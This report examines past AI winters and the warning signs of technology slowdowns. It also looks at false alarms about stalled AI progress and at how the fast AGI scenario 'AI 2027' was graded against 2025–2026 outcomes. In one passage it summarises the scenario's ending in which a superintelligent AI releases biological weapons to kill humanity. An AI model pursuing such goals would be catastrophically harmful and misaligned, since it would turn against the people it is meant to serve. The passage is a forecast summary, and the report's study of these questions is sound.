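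Cheaper substitutes are the least well-known cause, though they contributed to most of these episodes. ALPAC compared machine translation with human translators who were available for more work. Lighthill compared AI with conventional engineering, citing an automatic aircraft landing system that used classical control methods and outperformed human pilots. McCarthy replied that the system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would require AI. He was right about the science, but airlines didn't need to land in such conditions. In 1987, Lisp machines lost out to Sun's cheaper workstations. In each case AI competed with an existing alternative and could lose even while it was improving.

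No one has separated the effects of these causes statistically, and there are too few episodes to do so. Technical limits and exaggerated claims left the field vulnerable for years, and in most cases funding stopped when a funder began to demand practical results that someone else could supply for less.

### How general the winters were

Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, the years people usually describe as the worst. The group grew by about 23% a year, slightly faster than in the previous four years, and by mid-1978 one in eleven of the society's members belonged to it. References to artificial intelligence in English-language books also rose through the decade.

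Haigh suggests that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories most, and that people from those laboratories later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. This is plausible, but his figures measure interest, not funding. SIGART was cheap to join, so its membership could have grown while research budgets fell. This report defines an AI winter as a sharp fall in both funding and interest. Judging by Haigh's evidence, the field as a whole did not have one in the 1970s, though British researchers and the laboratories that lost DARPA contracts had good reason to use the word.

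He has no such doubts about the years after 1987, when interest fell along with funding. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak. But universities were teaching more of it during the decline. In 1991 the main American computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should cover. The decline may also have been mainly American and British. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

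## Which signs came before slowdowns, and which were false alarms

A warning sign is an observation that is more likely when progress is about to slow than when it is not. Before several technologies stalled, forecast dates kept moving later, costs rose and official reviewers lost patience. But the same things also happen to technologies that keep improving, and in those cases they are false alarms.

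### How much a sign is worth

Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology has a 20% chance of slowing down in the next few years. Then a sign appears that comes before 80% of slowdowns but also appears in 40% of periods that aren't followed by one. Out of 100 technologies with the same 20% chance, 20 would slow down, and the sign would appear for 16 of them. It would also appear for 32 of the 80 that didn't slow down. A slowdown would therefore follow 16 of the sign's 48 appearances, so seeing the sign raises the probability from 20% to only 33%.

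These percentages are invented, but they make it possible to see what matters most. In every row of this table, the sign comes before 80% of slowdowns:

| How often the sign appears when no slowdown follows | Probability of a slowdown once it appears |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% |

Someone who studies only slowdowns can learn how often a sign came before them but not how often it appears at other times, so they can't tell which of the four rows applies.

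A missing sign can also be informative. If the forecaster in the example looks for the sign and doesn't find it, the probability falls from 20% to about 8%. This is stronger evidence than finding the sign would be, because it divides the odds by three, while finding the sign only doubles them.

Two independent signs of this quality would raise the probability of a slowdown to 50%, and three would raise it to 67%. But signs are rarely independent. A missed date may lead a funder to order a review, and the review may lead to a budget cut. Counting all three as separate evidence would make a slowdown look more likely than it is.

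### Six signs and five slowdowns

Whether a sign came early depends on when the slowdown began, and all of these dates are debatable. The table uses 1974 and 1987 for the AI winters. It uses 1971 for supersonic flight, when Congress cancelled Boeing's airliner, and 2019 for driverless cars, when General Motors missed its target date for a large taxi service. It uses 1997 for fusion because the Joint European Torus reached a ratio of fusion power to heating power that year that nobody beat for more than twenty years.

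| Sign | AI, 1974 | AI, 1987 | Supersonic flight, 1971 | Driverless cars, 2019 | Fusion, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling investment | With | With | With | After | Before |
| Rising cost per gain | Before | Unclear | Before | Unclear | Before |
| Receding dates | Before | Not seen | Before | Before | Before |
| Demonstrations without deployment | Before | Not seen | Before | Before | Before |
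| Quietly narrowed goals | After | After | Not seen | Before | With |
| Critical official review | Before | With | Before | After | Before |

Dates slipped before four of the five slowdowns. During the 1960s, Good moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine from 1978 to about 1994. Concorde first flew in March 1969, about a year late. The fastest path in the American fusion plan of 1976 would have led to a power plant around 1990, but by 1980 Congress was aiming for 2000. In 2015 the technology consultancy Gartner estimated that driverless cars would become mainstream in five to ten years, and a year later it changed this to more than ten, according to Analytics India Magazine. The later estimate was better, since driverless cars still account for a tiny share of driving.

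Demonstrations without deployment also came before four of the slowdowns, but this sign is weaker than its record suggests, because every technology goes through a period when it works in demonstrations but nobody can buy it. In 1970, Concorde's two years of test flights would have looked like any other test programme.

A forecaster who relied on these two signs would have missed the collapse of 1987. DEC was using XCON every day, and hardly anyone was publishing dates for human-level AI, so few dates could slip. The only early sign was the researchers' own warnings, which were unofficial.

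Official reviews came before three of the slowdowns. The ALPAC and Lighthill reports preceded the cuts of the 1970s. In 1969 a panel of President Nixon's science advisers, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending government support for the American supersonic airliner, but Nixon kept the programme going until Congress stopped it. In 1995 another group of presidential advisers concluded that the planned growth of American fusion research was unaffordable, criticising its cost more than its results. These reviews are hard to use as evidence because funders commission them when they are already considering cuts and then act on the findings, so a review can cause the slowdown it seems to predict.

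The other rows depend more on judgement. Before 1974, Lighthill argued that the combinatorial explosion made each gain in AI far harder than the last, but he didn't measure the effect. The estimated cost of developing Concorde rose several-fold during the 1960s, and fusion researchers found that they needed larger machines. For expert systems, the best figures on upkeep date from 1989, after the slump had begun. Narrowed goals are the hardest sign to put a date on because companies don't announce them. Waymo opened its first paid service in December 2018 with a person behind the wheel, which in hindsight was a warning that other companies might miss their 2019 target dates.

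Each of these signs has also appeared without a lasting slowdown. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for over forty years, even though each doubling took more researchers. The National Ignition Facility reached its goal ten years after its target date. Video telephones were demonstrated for decades before nearly everyone had one. Waymo limited its service to a few mapped areas and later expanded to more than ten cities. Chess programs improved almost without pause after Lighthill's critical review.

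### When falling investment is a cause

Funding falls in an AI winter by definition, so the word "with" in the table's first row doesn't show whether the lost money caused the lack of progress. One way to find out is to look for a similar project that kept its funding. If it also stalled, money was probably not the main problem.

Congress ended the American supersonic airliner programme by cutting off its funds, but the cut was only the immediate cause. The British, French and Soviet governments kept paying for their aircraft, which found almost no customers. More money for Boeing would probably have produced a third unprofitable airliner.

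Falling investment partly caused the slowdown in fusion, because it led American machines to close early. But fully funded machines also fell short of their targets.

Loss of money played different roles in the AI winters. The Mansfield Amendment took funding from laboratories regardless of the merit of their work, so that cut was a cause of the slowdown. Sales of Lisp machines collapsed because ordinary computers had improved. Japan's Fifth Generation project kept its funding and still missed its main goals.

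Falling investment in driverless cars was mostly a result of delays. Ford and General Motors gave up only after missing their target dates. Waymo kept its backer and increased its paid rides about tenfold between 2024 and 2026, so Ford's exit did not mean that the technology had failed.

### The telecoms and dot-com bust

The dot-com bust of 2000 to 2002 is the clearest case of investment collapsing while a technology advanced. The Nasdaq index, which included most American internet companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. US venture capital investment dropped from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $22 billion in 2002. WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet backbones, went bankrupt in July 2002.

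Internet traffic continued to grow throughout. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, estimated how much data the main long-distance links in the United States carried each December:

| Year | Terabytes in December |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 |

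Traffic roughly doubled every year, so it about quadrupled from 2000 to 2002, the two worst years for investors. These estimates have wide margins, but traffic more than doubled even if the 2000 figure was at the top of its range and the 2002 figure at the bottom.

According to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), the crash came when investors realised that the capacity companies had built or were building greatly exceeded the traffic. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of American long-distance fibre grew fivefold, and better equipment increased what each fibre could carry about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold. By 2002 a single fibre with the latest equipment could carry 800 gigabits a second, more than twice the average flow of all US backbone traffic.

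Demand rose only fourfold, even though internet traffic rose about sixteenfold, because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997 it used 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by about 100% a year. Private lines and similar business services used 45% and grew by 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and grew by 10%. If those rates held for four years, total demand as a multiple of its 1997 level would be

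0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

Odlyzko blames the industry for assuming that the internet was growing at an astronomical rate and then applying that rate to the entire network. In September 2000, a UUNET executive said that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would be twenty doublings, or a millionfold increase. The belief may have come from a real but short burst of growth, since Odlyzko estimates that traffic grew about tenfold a year between 1994 and 1996.

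He compares such claims to those of the "traffic takers" who estimated demand for new lines during the British railway boom of the 1840s. One counted the sheep at a Wiltshire fair, assumed that the same number would travel every day, and doubled or tripled the result to allow for development.

In this case, falling investment signalled poor returns for the companies laying cable, but it did not indicate how much people would use the internet. The surplus even helped users by making data cheap to carry. Odlyzko advised treating long-distance fibre as a free resource from then on. He also wrongly expected people to download files more than they streamed video.

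### Gartner's hype cycle

The internet's path from boom to bust to everyday use fits a pattern that Gartner has promoted since 1995 as the hype cycle. Expectations of a new technology climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recover as people learn what the technology is good for. If most technologies followed this path, a loss of interest would usually be temporary.

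Most technologies don't follow Gartner's hype cycle, a curve on which the firm places dozens of technologies each year. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of these charts in 2016. The Economist extended his work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through a trough of despondency to wide use. Of those that enter the trough, six in ten do not recover. If the technologies that recover are the same ones that complete the cycle, about half of all technologies must enter the trough. The other half spread or disappear without a crash.

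The six-in-ten figure may be slightly too high, because technologies that had not recovered when counted may still do so. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't assume that a recovery will follow a slump in interest.

Many important technologies attracted little attention as they spread. The blog post *Worth Reading* (2020) lists Mullany's conclusions, one of which is that nobody noticed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. Analytics India Magazine noted with surprise that Gartner's 2016 chart of emerging technologies left out deep learning, the method behind nearly all later progress in AI.

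Few academic studies have tested the model. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies with Gartner's reports. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) reviewed the literature and found little beyond attempts to confirm that hype cycles exist. One such attempt examined several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2008 and found signs of hype cycles in all three technologies it covered.

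Shi and Herniman also point out that it is unclear what the hype cycle's vertical axis measures. Some users take it as expectations and others as visibility, neither of which is the same as performance. As 404 Media reported, Gartner declared in June 2024 that generative AI had passed its peak of inflated expectations and in most cases had yet to deliver the business value people anticipated. That could fairly describe customers' disappointment even though the models kept improving.

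### False alarms about AI

Between 2022 and 2025, critics, analysts and journalists repeatedly reported that AI was slowing down. They usually had real evidence but drew the wrong conclusions from it about what would happen next.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known claim in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He and a colleague had given GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The model continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus also cited research in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy, and a contest to play the dungeon game NetHack in which a program that manipulated symbols by explicit rules beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

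From this he inferred that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits", and that trustworthy AI would need symbol manipulation as well. The essay was more cautious than its title, but progress did not appear to stall after it. Within four months, a Google language model scored about four times as high on MATH as Steinhardt's forecasters had expected. It was larger than GPT-3, had extra training on scientific text and chose its answers by a vote among many attempts. GPT-4, released by OpenAI a year after the essay, was much better at everyday questions like the one about the juice.

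Two reports from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined the computing power used to train AI models. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing power as a famous model of 2012, and argued that such growth could not last long. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) reported that growth did appear to be slowing. A trend line with a bend fitted the largest models much better than a straight one. The time between OpenAI's main models had also doubled twice, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000.

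Lohn suggested that diminishing returns were already weakening demand for larger models. He calculated that, on a set of programming problems, a model that cost $10 million to train would succeed about 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74%, and a trillion-dollar model only 91%. He also found that users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, downloaded the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA 25 times as often as the largest. But he acknowledged that the most capable models weren't available there, so the data may have left out the people who needed them.

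Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used in AI, re-examined the trend with data up to May 2024. It also found strong evidence of a slowdown, but dated it to around 2018. Since then, the computing power used to train the ten largest models at any time had grown about 4.2-fold a year, with no sign of a further slowdown. Epoch couldn't establish why growth had slowed. One possibility was that early experiments were small compared with the computers available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large, dedicated clusters.

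Lohn had therefore observed a real change, and he was probably right that developers couldn't return to the growth of the 2010s. But a slowdown that had begun five years earlier was poor evidence that they were losing interest in larger models. His pattern of doubling gaps between GPT releases also didn't hold. It implied that GPT-5 would arrive about 2,000 days after GPT-4, in 2028, but OpenAI released it after about 880 days.

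In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a prominent advocate of scaling, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. Many people concluded that progress was levelling off. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* quotes a Hugging Face researcher, the head of a legal software company and Marcus in support of this view. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed, posting "There is no wall" without giving evidence.

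In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor thought both sides were too confident. They wrote that the sudden change of mood was based on very little new information, and that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. They also argued that a change in industry leaders' opinions was weak evidence, because those leaders were not much better informed than outsiders and had financial interests in what they said. In the following months, developers turned to models that work through a problem at length before answering. The gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad followed in July 2025.

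The reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025 was similar. Many users had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but found the new model only somewhat better than what they already had. The system that chose which version of the model would answer each question also malfunctioned on the first day. Critics took the launch as proof that progress had stalled. But most people had compared GPT-4 with a model from 2020 or 2022, whereas OpenAI had released its previous reasoning model, o3, less than four months before GPT-5. More frequent releases would bring smaller steps even if the pace of progress were unchanged. By the end of 2025, coding agents had improved enough to change Karpathy's mind about them, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, kept rising through 2026.

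### How far the sceptics were right

Sceptics can reply that they were talking about a particular method, training ever larger models on ever more text. Many of the later gains came from training on problems with checkable answers and from letting models use more computation on each answer, which Narayanan and colleagues call inference scaling. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay had been about why scaling would not lead to AGI.

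This argument has considerable merit. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model yet, was a modest improvement, and OpenAI soon withdrew it from its developer API. Lohn had also pointed out that clever methods could achieve more than additional spending. When he wrote, people had already adapted GPT-4 to score 94.4% on his programming problems, which was higher than his formula predicted for a trillion-dollar model.

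The reply doesn't make the broader claim correct, though. Someone who heard in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and planned for several years of slow progress, would have been badly wrong whichever method produced the gains. The new methods still train neural networks and need large amounts of computing power, so they don't fully depart from scaling. They are also not the remedy Marcus proposed, although models that write and run their own programs do manipulate symbols in a sense. His claim about AGI has no date, so nobody can score it yet.

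A warning sign applies to one trend. Clock speeds, for example, levelled off while transistor counts kept rising. Before using such a sign to forecast a general slowdown, a forecaster has to ask whether another source of progress could take over. Narayanan and colleagues expected inference scaling to bring rapid but unpredictable gains, larger in some fields than in others.

Such reports could still be informative after four false alarms in a row. If each had a 33% chance of being right, as in the opening example, and they were independent, all four would be wrong about one time in five. But their frequency counts against them. If someone announces every year that progress has hit a wall, the announcements will come before every slowdown and in every other period too, so they can't change the odds of a slowdown.

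### A small and hand-picked set

The five slowdowns in the table were chosen because they are famous, which is partly because so much went wrong, and not drawn at random from a list of technologies. Even in a random sample, five cases would be too few to show much. If a sign appeared before four out of five slowdowns, the 95% confidence interval for how often it precedes slowdowns would run from about 28% to 99%. The two AI winters also shared researchers and funders, so they count for less than two independent cases.

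Hindsight also makes the signs look more reliable. Anyone who knows that AI funding fell in 1974 and searches the preceding decade for a missed date or a harsh review will almost certainly find one. The same search would succeed for many technologies that did well, but few people have a reason to do it. Memory of false alarms makes the signs look less reliable, because people remember a confident prediction of failure best when it turns out to be wrong.

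A fair test would start with technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out. People who didn't know the outcomes would then record each sign year by year, much as Farmer and Lafond did in their hindcasts of costs. Gartner's old charts come closest to such a record, because the company placed each technology on them before anyone knew how it would turn out. But Gartner chose the technologies itself and recorded expectations, which can collapse while use of a technology doubles every year.

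## Fast and slow AI scenarios, and how one was graded

A scenario describes a sequence of events, such as AI agents becoming useful, taking over programming, and then changing AI research. Nobody expects every detail to come true, so counting correct predictions is a poor way to grade it. It is more useful to check whether events are following the scenario's path, and how fast.

### What makes a scenario testable

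To test a scenario, people need to know what they would observe if it were right, by what date, and what they would observe if a rival scenario were right. Many public claims leave out at least one of these. Anthropic, for example, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticises it for using vague terms and for predicting nothing about the time before powerful AI arrives, which means nobody can check the forecast until its deadline.

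The rival scenario matters because, as with warning signs, an observation is informative only if it is more likely under one scenario than the other. If a new record on a mathematics benchmark has a 90% chance under the fast scenario and an 80% chance under the slow one, seeing one barely changes the odds. If an AI system has a 60% chance of running a research project unaided under the fast scenario and a 10% chance under the slow one, seeing this multiplies the odds of the fast scenario by six.

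Some sceptics have published rival forecasts with dates. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". This contradicts the fast scenario, but "meaningfully" could be as hard to judge as the "wide access" that Gordon and Helmer's experts expected of computer storage.

### The fast case

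The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its research, which then produces better agents. The company fully automates programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings. In one, companies race ahead and a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 to kill humanity, and in the more hopeful one they slow down.

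Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published an earlier scenario in 2021 about the years to 2026. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, praises the 2021 scenario's accuracy in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* but lists some errors. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in 2022, two and three years earlier than he predicted. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't happen.

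Kokotajlo and his colleagues later explained that when they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, meaning they thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027. They also didn't expect the details to be right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another co-author, gave perhaps a 10 or 20% chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals described in the scenario.

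### The slow cases

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, described a slow and a fast scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025). The slow scenario was the slowest he could argue for, assuming no catastrophe or deliberate pause. AI keeps improving at self-contained tasks with clear right answers but struggles with messier ones. Agents stay unreliable, and commentators still announce "the Year of the Agent" well past 2030. Overcoming these limits takes breakthroughs that come only every few years. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but society works much as before.

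Newman's main reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a share *p* of a job *s* times as fast as a person, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher finishes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. In the slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the search for new breakthroughs.

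Narayanan and Kapoor, who in 2024 thought it premature to declare an end to scaling, argue for another slow-progress scenario in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. In a summary that a reader quotes in the comments on Second Thoughts, Newman reduces their view to three claims: success on benchmarks and in coding will be hard to repeat in broader settings, people will adopt even useful systems slowly, and AI won't become radically superhuman because the real world requires trial and error. The reader objected that all three could be true without making AI a normal technology. If so, confirming them would not settle the dispute.

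Another argument is that AI will speed up AI research, but friction will grow at the same time. Newman's slow scenario includes a version of this, in which training becomes so complex that progress stays difficult even as budgets rise. Suppose each doubling of an AI system's ability takes *r* times as much research as the one before, and each doubling also makes research *u* times as fast. Each doubling then takes *r*/*u* times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.5 and *u* is 1.3, each takes about 15% longer, so progress slows even though AI helps more every year. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 13% less time, and any number of doublings would fit into 7.5 times the length of the first. The calculation ignores physical limits, but it shows that the dispute is about whether *r* or *u* is larger. For transistors, *r* was well above 1, and companies kept up by hiring more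 researchers.

### Where the scenarios differ

The "fast" column in this table combines *AI 2027* with Newman's own fast scenario, which is slower. He had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

| Observation | Fast cases | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|
| **They differ** | | |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | 1.9-fold for software research by the end of 2026, then much more | About twofold, without a runaway increase |
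| Tasks with no clear right answer | AI improves quickly | AI improves slowly |
| Agents working alone for hours | Widely used from 2026 | Still unreliable after 2030 |
| Fundamentally new methods | At least one a year | One every few years |
| **They agree** | | |
| Scores in mathematics and coding | Rise quickly | Rise quickly |
| AI agents in 2025 | Impressive but unreliable | Mostly poor |
| Adoption outside AI companies | Can lag at first | Lags |

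A gold medal at the mathematics olympiad or a company's struggle to use AI agents is therefore not evidence for one scenario over the other. Newman wrote that the two views don't diverge until "strong AGI" arrives. Lifland replied that there would be earlier evidence, though it would need careful interpretation, and Newman softened his claim to "do not diverge much".

Newman had proposed his own early indicators. If AGI was only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all in 2026. They included reasoning that works outside mathematics and code, agents that resist scams, AI use by people other than enthusiasts, and growing investment in data centres. He thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see it.

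### Computing a pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The AI Futures Project is the organisation behind the scenario. They gave each quantity a pace, where 100% means that it advanced as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. In the simplest case,

pace = time the scenario allowed for a change ÷ time the change took

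OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, the leading AI company reached $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six to seven months. Its valuation therefore grew at about 30% to 50% of the scenario's pace, depending on which days in June and October one counts. The official figure was 44%.

For a quantity that never reached the predicted level, dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain gives a rough measure of pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 19% of the predicted pace.

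| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 44% |
| Its annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 116% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 19% |
| Task horizon at 80% success | Two versions | Between them | 66% or 104% |
| AI's speed-up of software research | See below | See below | 17% |

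The revenue figure comes from Lifland's remark that valuation and revenue averaged 80%, and the SWE-bench figure comes from the rough calculation above. The task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It has two pace figures because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress was slower than that graph predicted but slightly ahead of a typical run of the forecasting model behind it.

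### From fifteen predictions to 65%

Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The mean of all fifteen was 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these figures gave computing power too much weight, because they were less uncertain about how much of it companies would have than about what AI could do with it. So they averaged within each category first, then across categories. Depending on the kind of average, this gave 58 to 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%.

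To turn a pace into a date, they stretched the scenario. Its takeoff begins at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027. The same calculation with the other figures gives very different dates:

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Start of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | Speed-up of research alone | Mid-2035 |
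| 58% | Lowest average across categories | April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 |
| 75% | Mean of the fifteen predictions | August 2027 |
| 84% | Median of the fifteen predictions | May 2027 |

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers, which moved the whole takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

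After the grading, Lifland wrote on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations, which had scored 44%, were now about on trend.

### Why research speed-up scored only 17%

The lowest official score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Since this feedback drives the whole scenario, Newman argued that this score mattered more than the 65%. He took it to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low score came mostly from a change in their estimate of the starting point.

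Suppose, for example, that forecasters think AI already makes research 20% faster and predict that this speed-up will reach 32% a year later, a rise of 12 points. They then learn that the true starting figure was 10%, and a year later the speed-up is 22%. It has risen by 12 points, exactly as predicted. But measured from the original estimate of 20%, it has risen by only 2 points, which is 17% of the predicted pace.

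The two readings imply very different delays. If the starting point was too high but growth is as predicted, the speed-up in this example stays ten months behind schedule. If growth runs at 17% of the predicted pace, everything takes about six times as long.

Lifland and Kokotajlo had a good reason to lower the starting point. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had randomly allowed or forbidden experienced open-source programmers to use early-2025 AI tools on each task. The programmers took longer when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project points out that METR published this result after *AI 2027* appeared. Later evidence was more favourable to AI tools but weaker. Half of the technical staff in an Anthropic survey thought that AI at least doubled their coding speed, but coding is only part of AI research, and researchers also have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

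Lifland's comment on Second Thoughts adds to the confusion by describing progress as "17% slower" than predicted. That would mean 83% of the predicted pace, which isn't low, so he probably meant 17% of the predicted pace.

### Weaknesses of the grade

Kokotajlo and Lifland were grading their own work, and a good grade would make people take their warnings more seriously. For the numerical predictions, they mainly used the less flattering method, averaging by category, which gave a lower pace than counting each prediction equally. The descriptive predictions were easier to grade generously. They rated most of these as on pace, though they admitted that one long passage about how companies train models had already been true when they wrote it. They also acknowledged misses, including their picture of a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026 the lead among American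 companies was at most two months. A reader gave only a B or B-minus to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", since the word could mean every day or every few months.

The quantities people can grade may also not be the ones that matter most. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade whether a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended. Another doubted that scores on coding tasks show when AI could take over software engineering, which involves much more than separate tasks. Lifland and Kokotajlo made no predictions for several harder benchmarks because those did not exist in April 2025.

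An average can also hide a bottleneck. Suppose AI research needs good judgement about which experiments to run, and this judgement improves at 20% of the predicted pace while computing power, revenue and coding ability all grow at 100%. The average is 80%, but the slow improvement in judgement would determine when the takeoff happened. Averaging is reasonable for rough measurements of the same underlying progress but misleading for separate requirements, and the grading includes both.

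The most serious weakness is that 2025 was the easy part to predict. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which AI keeps improving in a familiar way until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions for 2025 are weak evidence for the second story, because most slow scenarios predict much the same for that year. They do show that the forecasters understood current trends better than someone who had expected AI to stall.

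### Outside assessments

Early outside checks were favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the scenario had timed for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. The writer described events as one month behind the scenario and noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. A one-month delay in about half a year means events moved at roughly 80% of the scenario's pace, and at that rate the delay would grow to several months by 2027.

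Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (April 2026) found that the scenario had correctly predicted that agents would succeed unevenly. Shopping and browsing agents had attracted few users, while coding and research agents had improved greatly. The article also concluded that the loop in which better coding agents speed up research was already visible, but its evidence was largely statements by Anthropic's managers.

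Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey of other forecasters and suggests that some of the errors were common. Respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, so it is not a fully independent check.

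Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the harshest assessment, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work in autumn 2026. Naam estimated that AI completed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. The original *AI 2027* curve had implied tasks more than a hundred times as long. He also found that the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October, although fast exponential growth would close a hundredfold gap, about seven doublings, in a few years.

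The comparison is not quite fair, because *AI 2027* used METR's scale, which measures a task by the time a generally skilled person would need to do it. An expert already working on the project may be up to ten times faster, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues knew. Naam accepts this, but it explains only a factor of ten. The rest of the gap suggests that success on tidy tasks carries over poorly to messy ones, as both Newman's slow scenario and *AI as Normal Technology* predict.

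### The METR report of November 2026

In November 2026 METR reported on the indicator that Newman had doubted outsiders would see. Anthropic had given METR's researchers access to internal data and staff for about eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main result, that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

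Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this with their scenario, *AI 2027*. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as normal. They calculated that this speedup, the closest quantity to the one that had scored worst in February, was five months ahead of the scenario.

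A 1.7-fold acceleration of all progress would require a larger acceleration of software research, because some progress comes from larger computers, which AI does little to speed up so far. If software research accounts for half of all progress, an assumption made here only for illustration, it would have to run 2.4 times as fast. That is above both the 1.9 that *AI 2027* gave for the end of 2026 and the twofold speed-up in Newman's slow scenario.

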